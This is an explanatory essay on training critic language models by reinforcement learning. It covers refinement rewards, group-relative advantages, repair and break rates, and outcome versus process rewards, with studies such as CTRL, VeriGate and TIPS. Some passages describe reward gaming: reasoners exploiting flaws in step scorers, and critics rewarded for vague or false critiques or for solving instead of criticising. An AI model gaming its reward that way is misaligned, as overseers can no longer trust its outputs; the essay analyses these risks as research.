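# Rewarding verifier models for the effect of their critiques: process rewards and the risks of credit assignment in reinforcement learning

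## The loop of answer, critique and revision

A critic (or verifier) is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer, then writes a critique of that answer. The critique contains a verdict on whether the answer is correct, reasons for the verdict, and usually a suggested change. The model that gave the answer, called the reasoner (or the actor, policy, generator or solver), then reads the critique and answers again. In reinforcement learning, "critic" can also mean a network that predicts how much reward is still to come, but that older meaning is not the one used here.

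In one round of the loop, the reasoner might get this problem: a baker buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs, 8 eggs break, and each cake takes 4 eggs, so how many cakes can she bake? The reasoner multiplies 5 by 12, divides the 60 eggs by 4 and answers 15. The critic writes that the answer is incorrect because the division includes the 8 broken eggs, and that the reasoner should subtract them before dividing. The reasoner then divides 52 by 4 and answers 13. In training, an oracle scores both answers. The oracle is whatever check decides correctness, such as a reference answer in mathematics or a set of unit tests for code. Here the reference answer is 13, so the oracle returns 0 for the first answer and 1 for the revised one.

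The critic writes its critique without seeing the oracle's result, and after training there is usually no oracle, so it must also handle correct answers. If the reasoner had answered 13 at first, the critic should have told it to change nothing. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, point out that earlier methods, which prompted a model for critiques without training it, often used an oracle at test time to separate right answers from wrong ones. The critic then didn't have to judge correctness itself, and without the oracle those methods tend to stall.

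### What critics are for

The most direct use of the loop is to improve answers at run time. Xi and colleagues trained a critic from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks.

Critics can also help train the reasoner, either by supplying a reward where no oracle exists or by turning failed attempts into better ones that the reasoner can learn from. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent and compares the agent's second attempts when it receives a critique with a control in which it samples again without one, using the same amount of compute. Late in training on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the second attempt raised the reward by 7.54 points with the critique and by 0.23 without it.

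People cannot easily check a long proof or a large change to a program. A critic that points to the faulty line may also let them judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and Xi and colleagues give it as a main reason for training critics.

The requirements for a critique depend on its use. If it is used to improve an answer at run time, the reasoner only has to end up with the right answer. If a person relies on the critique, its reasons need to be true and the person needs to be able to follow them. If the critic's verdicts are used as rewards, they need to be correct, because each wrong verdict becomes a wrong reward.

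*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. Its reasoner was GPT-3, which the researchers could not retrain and could reach only by sending it text. They trained a critic less than one two-hundredth the size of GPT-3, first to imitate example critiques and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for how close GPT-3's revised output came to a reference text. On one task, putting lists of words in alphabetical order, GPT-3 alone sorted 63.7% of the lists exactly right. With critiques from the critic trained only by imitation, the figure fell to 38.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 66.1%. However, the fixed instruction "Improve the answer." reached 65.9% without a critic, and critiques known to be correct reached 75.9%.

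Akyürek and colleagues judged critiques by the final result rather than by their text, because many different critiques can lead to the same correct answer. They found the critiques mostly intelligible but noted that nothing in the method explicitly kept them that way. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) continues this line of work, but drops the imitation stage and trains the critic directly on the outcome of an agent's task after it receives advice.

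### How a critic learns from a score

Reinforcement learning on text doesn't require example critiques for the critic to copy. The critic writes several critiques of the same answer, a rule scores each one, and training adjusts the critic's parameters to make higher-scoring critiques more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with new questions.

To write this down, let $x$ be the question, $y$ the first answer, $c$ the critique and $y'$ the revised answer. The critic is a probability distribution over texts, $\pi_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, and the reasoner is another, $\pi_\theta$. Xi and colleagues train the critic to maximise

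$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y),\;y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y,c)}\big[\,r(x,y,c,y')\,\big]$$

which is the average reward over the critiques the critic would write and the revisions the reasoner would make after reading them. In practice they also subtract a penalty for drifting far from the model that the critic started as. The formula leaves the reward $r$ open, and almost everything in dispute about training critics is a dispute about what to put there.

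The critic climbs this objective by following its gradient, known as the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,A\;\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)\,\big]$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains such an expression as a product of two parts. The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction to move the parameters to make this critique more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the critique did than expected. The update makes the critique more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

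The critic's gradient contains no derivative of the reasoner, because the reasoner's revision depends on the words of the critique and not directly on the critic's parameters. The reasoner therefore counts as part of the environment. This is why RL4F could train a critic for GPT-3, whose weights only OpenAI could access, using only the text that GPT-3 returned.

What remains is to decide what "could be expected" means. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual answers, from a running average of past rewards to a second network that predicts the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper one that many critic papers now use, the group-relative advantage. Take a group of $G$ attempts at the same input, and compare each with the group's mean:

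$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the baker's first answer, and each critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised answer it leads to is correct and 0 otherwise. If exactly one of the four revised answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Critique (invented) | Revised answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
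|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect: take away the 8 broken eggs first | 13 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Correct: no change needed | 15 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Incorrect: 5 × 12 is not 60 | 16 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Check your work again | 15 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update pushes the critic towards texts like the first and away from the other three. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the division gives extra weight to inputs on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, since their standard deviation is small. It is less clear whether this is a fault, because a question that only one attempt in many gets right may be the most useful one to learn from.

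### Credit, outcome and process

The +1.73 in the table applies to every word of the first critique. If that critique had also contained a false remark about the price of eggs, the update would have made the false remark more likely along with the useful advice. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an attempt deserves the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem in the training of language models and explains that a reward at the end carries little information about which token, step, tool call or agent produced the result. Adding a critic means credit must also be divided between two models, since the reasoner might have noticed the broken eggs on a second look anyway.

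An outcome reward depends only on the end result of an attempt, while a process reward is given for something produced along the way. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two for a model that solves mathematics problems. Under outcome supervision, the solution gets one score, which all its tokens share. Under process supervision, a separate model scores each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so the scores of earlier steps don't count towards it. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, process supervision gave better results on both benchmarks tested. Zhang regards models that score steps as a form of credit assignment, because they divide a final reward among the steps.

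Most writing on process rewards is about rewarding the reasoner's steps, which trains the reasoner. In the baker's problem, such a reward would score "5 × 12 = 60" well and "60 ÷ 4 = 15" badly. To train the critic, the process reward goes to the critique instead, which is an intermediate product of the whole round because it comes after the first answer and before the revised one. The two rewards are easy to confuse because a critique may itself go through the reasoner's steps one by one.

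*ProCrit* (2026), for example, trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in pairs of images and text. It samples a group of critiques per input and rewards each with the sum of three scores, one for following the required format, one for rating correct answers high and incorrect ones low, and one for feedback that leads a frozen reasoner to an observable improvement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) is stricter and rewards a critique only if it names a real weakness, the reasoner acts on it, and the answer improves in that respect. The simplest scheme, shown in the table above, rewards the critic for the correctness of the revised answer. This refinement reward is given to an intermediate product but depends only on the end result, so it is an outcome reward in the sense just given.

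### Repair rate and break rate

A critique can help a wrong answer and it can harm a right one, and a single figure for accuracy mixes the two effects. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct after the critique. The break rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. Together with the initial accuracy they fix the final accuracy:

final accuracy = initial accuracy × (1 − break rate) + (1 − initial accuracy) × repair rate

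The first term counts the correct answers that stay correct, and the second counts the wrong answers that the round corrects. This formula doesn't depend on how critics behave, so it holds for any procedure that answers the same question twice.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derive the identity using the share of correct answers kept (1 minus the break rate) and measure both rates for models of that time. They used no separate critic and simply gave each model the question a second time. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct broke 8.3% of its correct answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo broke only 3.2% of its correct answers and repaired 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Because it started with far more correct answers than wrong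 ones, it lost about 3 points to broken answers and gained only about 1.5 from repairs.

Both rates depend on the reasoner as well as the critic. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the reasoner to accept useful criticism and resist harmful criticism. For Qwen3.5-4B, this raised average accuracy after criticism from 38.15% to 51.49%, while the best other training method in the comparison reached 41.71%. A critic's score may therefore partly reflect how the reasoner it is paired with responds to criticism.

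The identity also extends to several rounds, with the final accuracy of one round as the initial accuracy of the next. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that both rates stay constant from round to round, and offers experimental support for this. It shows that accuracy then settles where repairs and breakages balance, at repair rate ÷ (repair rate + break rate). With the GSM8K rates above, this limit is about 84% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, well above its initial accuracy, and about 88% for GPT-4 Turbo, below its initial accuracy. Both limits are calculated on the assumption that the rates from one round persist, not measured.

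## Why a reward on the outcome alone teaches slowly

When a critic's reward depends only on the revised answer, the critic receives one number per critique, usually 0 on hard questions. Researchers call such a reward sparse, a term that covers three problems with different remedies.

A reward on the outcome alone teaches slowly when success is rare. If one critique in a hundred leads to a correct revised answer, the critic writes about a hundred critiques before training has one to reinforce. Easier questions or a better starting model help, but dividing the reward more finely doesn't, because failed critiques earn no reward to divide.

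The reward can also be coarse, since a long text gets a single score, with no indication of which part earned it. Zhang estimates that a solution to a school arithmetic problem takes about 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) and a solution to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.29 bits if 5% of attempts succeed. In one software-engineering example that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, the dozens of correct calls after it receive the same penalty.

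Finally, all the attempts in a group can score alike. Every group-relative advantage is then zero, and the reward changes nothing in the model.

### When a whole group scores alike

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the chance of such a group. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, they all receive the same reward with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts per question, the formula gives these values:

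| Success rate on the question | All eight fail | All eight succeed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | under 0.1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% | under 0.1% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% | under 0.1% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 95% | under 0.1% | 66% | 66% |

At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts are wasted because every attempt fails (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). Groups of 32 would cut that share to 19% but take four times the compute.

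The formula uses the success rate on a single question, so an average over many questions can mislead. A model that always solves half its questions and never solves the others has an average success rate of 50% but produces no informative groups. Agrawal and colleagues' results were closer to this case than to the 50% row of the table. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every attempt failed on 45.6% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass through the training data lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A larger model helped little, since the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family started at 41.7% and 79.2%.

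Agrawal and colleagues regard groups in which every attempt succeeds as mostly harmless, because the model has already learned those questions. That is reasonable when training a reasoner, but less so when training a critic. Suppose the reasoner's first answer to the baker problem is 13, which is correct, and it keeps that answer whatever the critic writes. All eight critiques then earn a reward of 1, including any that call the answer incorrect, so training doesn't discourage the false verdict.

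### Noise from the second model

When an exact oracle scores the reasoner, attempts with different rewards must have ended in different answers. The critic's reward, however, depends on a revision that the reasoner samples at random, so the same critique can earn 1 on one occasion and 0 on the next. A group of critiques with mixed rewards may therefore contain nothing to learn from. For example, if every group consists of eight identical critiques that each lead to a correct revision half the time, over 99% of groups will have nonzero advantages, all of them noise.

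Every critique in a group addresses the same question and the same first answer. Zhang shows that comparing actions from the same restored starting point, with the same procedure afterwards, gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them. The noise therefore averages out, but only over many comparisons, so the critic learns slowly. Concern about this variance also shaped CTRL, a method for training code critics.

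To see how large the noise is, let $q(c)$ be the probability that the reasoner revises correctly after reading critique $c$. If the reward is the average over $K$ independent revisions, its variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r)=\mathrm{Var}\big(q(c)\big)+\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\big[q(c)\,(1-q(c))\big]$$

The first part comes from real differences between critiques, and the second comes from the reasoner's chance variation. Extra revisions shrink only the second.

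Suppose the reasoner answers correctly 70% of the time after the critique "Take away the 8 broken eggs first" and 40% of the time after "Check your work again". If the critic writes both equally often, the first part of the variance is 0.0225 and the second is 0.225 with one revision, so the noise is ten times the signal. The next table compares one critique of each kind. The success rates are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

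| Revisions per critique | Useful critique scores higher | Tie | Vague critique scores higher | Revisions for a group of 8 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 46% | 12% | 8 |
| 4 | 71% | 19% | 10% | 32 |
| 16 | 94% | 3% | 3% | 128 |

With one revision each, the vague critique wins or ties more than half the time. Sixteen revisions each almost always show which critique is better, but the reasoner then has to write 128 answers for each question and the oracle has to check them all.

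The extra revisions also take computing power away from other uses. If writing a critique took no computing power, it would be better to use each revision on a new critique, since that would both average out the reasoner's noise and sample more critiques. If a critique takes as much computing power as a revision, the best number of revisions per critique in this example is about three, the square root of the ratio of noise to signal. This is a rough guide because it treats the variance of the reward as the only source of error in the update.

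### Step scores as a fallback

VeriGate trains a reasoner and addresses groups in which every attempt fails. Its extra signal comes from a model that scores each step of a solution. Such models make mistakes, which a reasoner trained on their scores can learn to exploit. Agrawal and colleagues therefore rely on the oracle whenever a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, and use step scores only if all eight attempts are wrong.

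In that case the credit for a step is the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the solution, as under process supervision in *DeepSeekMath*. Unlike *DeepSeekMath*, VeriGate normalises after adding the scores, by subtracting the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and dividing by their standard deviation.

The subtraction gives some protection, because the advantages don't change if the reasoner finds a style that raises every sum in the group by the same amount. But a uniform rise in the step scores can still change the advantages. If every score goes up by 0.1, the sum at the first step of a ten-step solution goes up by 1.0 and the sum at its last step by only 0.1, so a longer solution can gain an advantage from its length. The risk is realistic, since Agrawal and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions their step scorer overrated were generally longer than others.

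They trained on MATH and tested on six sets of mathematics problems. They report average relative gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one, and over two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single test set.

Their comparisons on the smaller model are more informative than the headline:

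| Training signal, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| Oracle only | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step-by-step advantages, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Each form of step score did worse than the oracle alone when applied to every question. Even the crude product of scores recovered most of VeriGate's gain when applied only to groups of failures. Choosing when to use the step scores apparently mattered more than how finely they divided the credit, though the differences are small and come from single benchmark results.

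A critic could use the same rule, with a scorer that grades the parts of a critique only when every revised answer is wrong. That scorer would have to judge whether a criticism is sound without a correct revision to confirm it, which is harder than spotting an arithmetic error.

### The statistical case for outcome rewards

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) argues that outcome rewards may look inferior because of the algorithms that learn from them, since outcomes contain nearly as much usable information as step rewards would.

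They consider attempts of $H$ steps for which the learner knows only the total reward. The learner fits a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to every step, choosing it so that the step rewards add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. Their theorem bounds the resulting error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy $\pi$ (any way of choosing steps),

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D_O|}}$$

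The left side is the gap between the policy's average reward under the fitted function and its true average reward. $|\mathcal D_O|$ is the number of attempts in the data, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, the policy that collected the data, took it there. The number of attempts needed for a given precision therefore grows with the cube of $H$, whereas many researchers had expected exponential growth. A learner can use $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards and then run an ordinary algorithm that requires them.

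The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- One fixed policy collected all the data beforehand.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The total is the sum of the step rewards and lies between 0 and 1.
- The data cover the actions of the new policy, so that $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is not too large.

A function that overrates one step and underrates the next by the same amount still gets the total right, but shared states limit such errors. If many attempts reach the same state by different routes and leave it by different routes, the error before that state must cancel the error after it in every combination, which is possible only if each error barely varies from route to route. In the baker's problem, two solutions might both reach "52 eggs remain", one by subtracting all 8 broken eggs at once and the other by subtracting them box by box.

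For a language model, however, the state is usually the whole text so far, so two texts that differ at any point never return to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole texts. If a new critic makes each token of a 200-token critique 10% more likely than the old critic did, it makes the whole critique about 190 million times more likely (1.1 to the power of 200). The theorem still holds, but its bound is far too loose to guarantee fast learning.

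The comparison is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only step rewards that add up to the outcome reward. A person who marks a reason as false provides a different kind of information, which outcome rewards don't necessarily contain, even when added together.

Another of their results applies more directly to critics. If the learner can restart from any intermediate point and observe how attempts end, using each step's advantage as a process reward leads to the same best policy. A step's advantage is the average result after it minus the average result expected before it. This works because the advantages along an attempt add up, on average, to the new policy's reward minus a fixed constant. Rewarding the average result after a step, without the subtraction, can lead to a worse policy. Running several revisions per critique and subtracting the group's mean estimates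 this kind of advantage, so an outcome oracle can supply a process reward for critiques if there is enough compute for the extra revisions.

Most critics learn online, from critiques that they write during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to this case. It presents an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone, using a number of attempts that grows with $H^3$ and with a coverage measure for the whole problem. But it also presents a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on $d$ parameters, in which learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. A critique and its revision also form two steps, although the proof relies on a specially built reward that the rewards for real critiques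 may not resemble. Outcome rewards can therefore be at a severe statistical disadvantage online, even though they have no general one offline, given coverage.

### Whether the outcome depends on the reasons

Experiments can test the optimistic view more directly. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge solutions, using a method called TIPS. The model reads a problem and a solution, reasons in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if this verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the step marks. No second model revises the solution, so none adds noise to the reward, but the model can still guess the correct verdict.

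They tested the step marks on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. After training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong, the scores improved sharply:

| Starting model | ProcessBench F1 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 |

When Fan and colleagues trained the first of these models on step labels estimated from many sampled continuations, it reached only 61.7. The written reasoning was essential. One pass through the data improved the model's score by 13.9 points when it could reason before giving its marks, but by only 0.7 points when it could not.

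On agent tasks, such as web research and tool use, the gains were much smaller. The share of attempts in which the model found the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, but it fell by 3.2 points for one model on one of the four test sets. Fan and colleagues suggest that an agent often fails because it never took a necessary action, so no single step in the record is clearly wrong.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. Let $D$ be the correct verdict, $Y$ the correct step marks, $Z$ the model's written reasoning and $R$ the model's internal representation before it starts to reason. Then

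$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning adds about the steps. The right side contains the uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning, the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty about the verdict that remains even when every step mark is known. In mathematics the last term is small, because the steps largely determine whether the answer is right. In agent tasks it is larger, which fits the weaker results.

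However, the inequality explains less than it seems to. A right-or-wrong verdict contains at most one bit of information, so the bound can never guarantee more than one bit about the steps. A model may have to distinguish eleven possibilities to find the first error among ten steps or recognise that there is none, which takes up to about 3.5 bits. Much of the measured improvement must therefore come from abilities the models already had. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, support this reading. Its verdicts improved throughout training, but it got better at locating errors only briefly and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise wrong solutions without working out where they went wrong.

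Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that such a split is common. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles and data manipulation, rewarding only the final answer, and tracked the causal importance and sufficiency of its written reasoning. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at successive points and checked how much the probability of the model's answer changed. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked a second model to work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

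Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency in 17. Both rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On many of the other tasks, the model apparently did not need to reason. On the tasks where both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues found that the model did about as well when trained to answer immediately as when trained to reason (5 points better on average). On the remaining tasks, it scored 18 points higher when trained to reason.

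The two studies are compatible, because training on outcomes improves the reasons only to the extent that the outcome depends on them. In TIPS, the model could hardly reach a correct verdict without checking the steps, while in many of Yu and colleagues' tasks it could skip them. Either could be true of a critic, depending on the reasoner. If the reasoner would notice the broken eggs as soon as it read the word "incorrect", the critic would earn the same reward for a sound explanation, an empty one or a false one, so the reward would not teach it to prefer the sound one.

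Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. On eight tasks where the model reasoned poorly, they first trained it to imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, then applied the same outcome training as before. Causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. They also added each measure to the reward, which improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. The model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they checked the results with a stricter version of the measure that removes any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

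## Rewarding a critique by the correctness of the revised answer

A reward on the outcome teaches slowly, but it needs nothing except an oracle. The simplest way to train a critic is therefore to reward it whenever the revised answer is correct. Let $R(y)$ be the oracle's result for an answer $y$, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The refinement reward is

$$r(x,y,c,y')=R(y')$$

A critique's average reward is $q(c)$, the probability that the reasoner revises correctly after reading it.

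The average refinement reward equals the repair rate when the first answer was wrong, and 1 minus the break rate when it was correct. Averaged over all questions, the reward is therefore the final accuracy, so a critic that maximises it has to repair wrong answers and leave correct ones alone.

Some researchers reward the improvement instead. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WebLoop, which trains one model to write web pages, criticise them and revise them. It measures a critique's helpfulness as the average score of three revisions minus the score of the original page. The subtraction doesn't change group-relative advantages, because every critique in a group addresses the same page and so has the same score subtracted.

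### The argument and its three premises

Researchers often justify the refinement reward in a single sentence. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *RealCritic*, a benchmark for critics, that "a high-quality critique should naturally lead to a more accurate solution". They wanted a better measure than the correctness of the critic's verdict, which an earlier benchmark used to grade critiques. People who read critiques from that benchmark rated 26.0% of them as low quality despite a right verdict, and 14.6% as high quality despite a wrong one. By the same figures, a right verdict was no sign of a good critique in this sample, since people approved of 68% of the critiques with a right verdict and 78% of those with a wrong one.

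However, the sentence runs from good critiques to correct answers, and the reward needs the reverse. It assumes that a critique followed by a correct answer was a good one. That takes three premises:

1. The critique caused the correct revision.
2. It did so by pointing out what was wrong with the answer.
3. What helps this reasoner is a good critique in general.

If all three hold, paying for correct revisions pays for good critiques. What follows tests them.

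The reasoner might have corrected its answer without the critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared revisions written with and without a critique. The critiques appeared to help only when the researchers picked the most helpful of several. Sampling many revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work better for the same amount of computing power.

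A critique can also lead to a correct revision without pointing out the error. In RealCritic the critic writes the correction itself, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it could skip the criticism and solve the problem again. They adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a similar problem when they used a weak model to criticise a stronger one. They kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, but these could still be vague or irrelevant, so they added a separate check that the critique was useful as guidance. They also argue that a weak critic need not find the error, because it may be enough to say that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking. Such a critique can improve accuracy without explaining what went wrong.

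The third premise fails if the critic adapts to one reader. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* reports an experiment in which larger reasoners improved more than smaller ones after reading the same critiques. The same critique can therefore earn different rewards depending on which reasoner reads it.

One of Jin and colleagues' experiments supports the argument. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. For each question, they looked for a critique after which a wrong answer had become right, and reused it on the strong model's other answers to that question. With 16 attempts per question, at least one revised answer was correct on 92.4% of the questions. The figure was 87.4% with a randomly chosen critique, and 83.3% when they preferred a critique after which a right answer had become wrong. If the original success had been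 pure luck, the reused critiques should have done no better than random ones. But a critique that names the right option would also help every attempt, so the result supports the first premise more than the second.

### CTRL: a critic trained with unit tests

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, apply the refinement reward to code with a method called CTRL. They consider critique quality hard to measure directly, so they use the correctness of the revised program as a proxy. The reasoner is Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, whose weights stay fixed. The critic starts as a copy of the same model. They trained the critic on 18,820 programming problems with unit tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

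The critic works without seeing the test results, and its prompt tells it not to provide direct solutions.

An untrained critic rarely writes anything that leads to a correct program, so Xie and colleagues begin with a stage of imitation. They run each first program and turn the result into a hint:

- If the program passes every test, the hint recommends brief positive feedback.
- If it fails every test, the hint recommends asking for a fresh start.
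- If it passes some tests, the hint gives a failed input with the expected and actual outputs.
- If it crashes, the hint gives the faulty block of code and the error message.

The model writes a critique while it can see the hint. The researchers throw out critiques that mention the hint, then train the model to write the remaining ones without seeing it. The model learns to infer from the code what the tests would have shown.

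In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the reasoner writes four first programs for each problem, and the critic writes a group of eight critiques of each program. The reasoner revises once per critique, unit tests score the result, and training uses the group-relative advantage. These settings work out to about 1.2 million critiques over two passes through the data.

Xie and colleagues give the high variance of the gradient as a reason for choosing this scheme. The gradient sums over all possible critiques and, for each critique, all possible revisions, and they state that its variance is proportional to the number of possible critiques times the number of possible solutions. Taken literally, this cannot be right, since both numbers are enormous and training still worked. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 however many texts are possible. They are still right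 to worry about variance, because the reasoner's random revisions add noise to the reward.

They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses a value network to predict the reward, but the network's predictions were unstable. Their explanation is that a critique's accuracy, completeness and usefulness depend on one another, so the critique succeeds or fails as a whole and a network cannot easily identify which part led to the reward. They replaced the network's predictions with the average reward of the group.

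Dropping the value network removes an unreliable estimate, but it doesn't solve the problem that made the estimate unreliable, because all the tokens in a critique still share one advantage. The evidence against the value network is also weak, since the paper plots the network's predictions over training but gives no final accuracy for a critic trained with it.

### What the CodeContests results consist of

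On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the reasoner's first programs were correct 7.88% of the time. Its own untrained critiques raised this to 8.36%, and the fully trained critic raised it to 11.76%. After three rounds of critique and revision, 15.15% were correct.

Xie and colleagues also report how many programs each method repaired and broke. They describe these figures as shares of the initially wrong and the initially correct programs, but the figures add up only if both are shares of all problems (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). The last two columns below convert them into repair and break rates.

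| Feedback given to the reasoner | Correct | Repaired, of all | Broken, of all | Repair rate (calculated) | Break rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | | | |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% | 2.6% | 17% |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Critic after imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 3.8% | 38% |
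| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 5.1% | 11% |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% | 8.8% | 11% |

The loss of 1.82% means that the untrained critic broke almost a quarter of the programs that had been correct. Imitation made the critic better at repairing programs but much worse at leaving correct ones alone, and the two effects cancelled out. Reinforcement learning then added 3.4 points, of which about 2.2 came from breaking fewer programs and 1.2 from repairing more.

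These break rates are based on few cases. The percentages are consistent with 165 problems run with five random seeds, which would give 65 initially correct programs. I calculate from this that the untrained critic broke 15 of them, the critic after imitation 25, and the critic after reinforcement learning 7. The direction of the differences is clear enough, but the exact rates could easily change on another set of problems.

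The repair rates also show that the refinement reward gives little signal at the start. If every wrong program had a 2.5% chance of repair, 82% of groups of eight critiques would contain no success. At the 3.8% reached after imitation, the share would be 73%. Real programs differ in difficulty, which would raise these shares, but the training problems may have been easier than CodeContests, which would lower them. So the imitation stage was useful even though it did not change accuracy.

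Xie and colleagues trained the critic on single rounds only, but its advantage grew when they repeated the loop. After five rounds, accuracy reached 16.24% with the trained critic, 12.48% with GPT-4o as the critic and 9.21% with the untrained critic. This agrees with their simulation of repeated rounds, which used assumed repair and break rates. The critic also helped when GPT-4o was the reasoner, a pairing not used in training. The gains from one round were smaller on the other two code benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 30.54% to 33.21% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.83% to 78.84% on the easier MBPP+.

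### How far CTRL supports the premises

The reasoner's weights never changed, so the difference between 8.36% and 11.76% must come from the critiques. The first premise therefore holds on average, because the trained critic's text caused additional correct programs. It may still fail for a particular critique that earned a reward.

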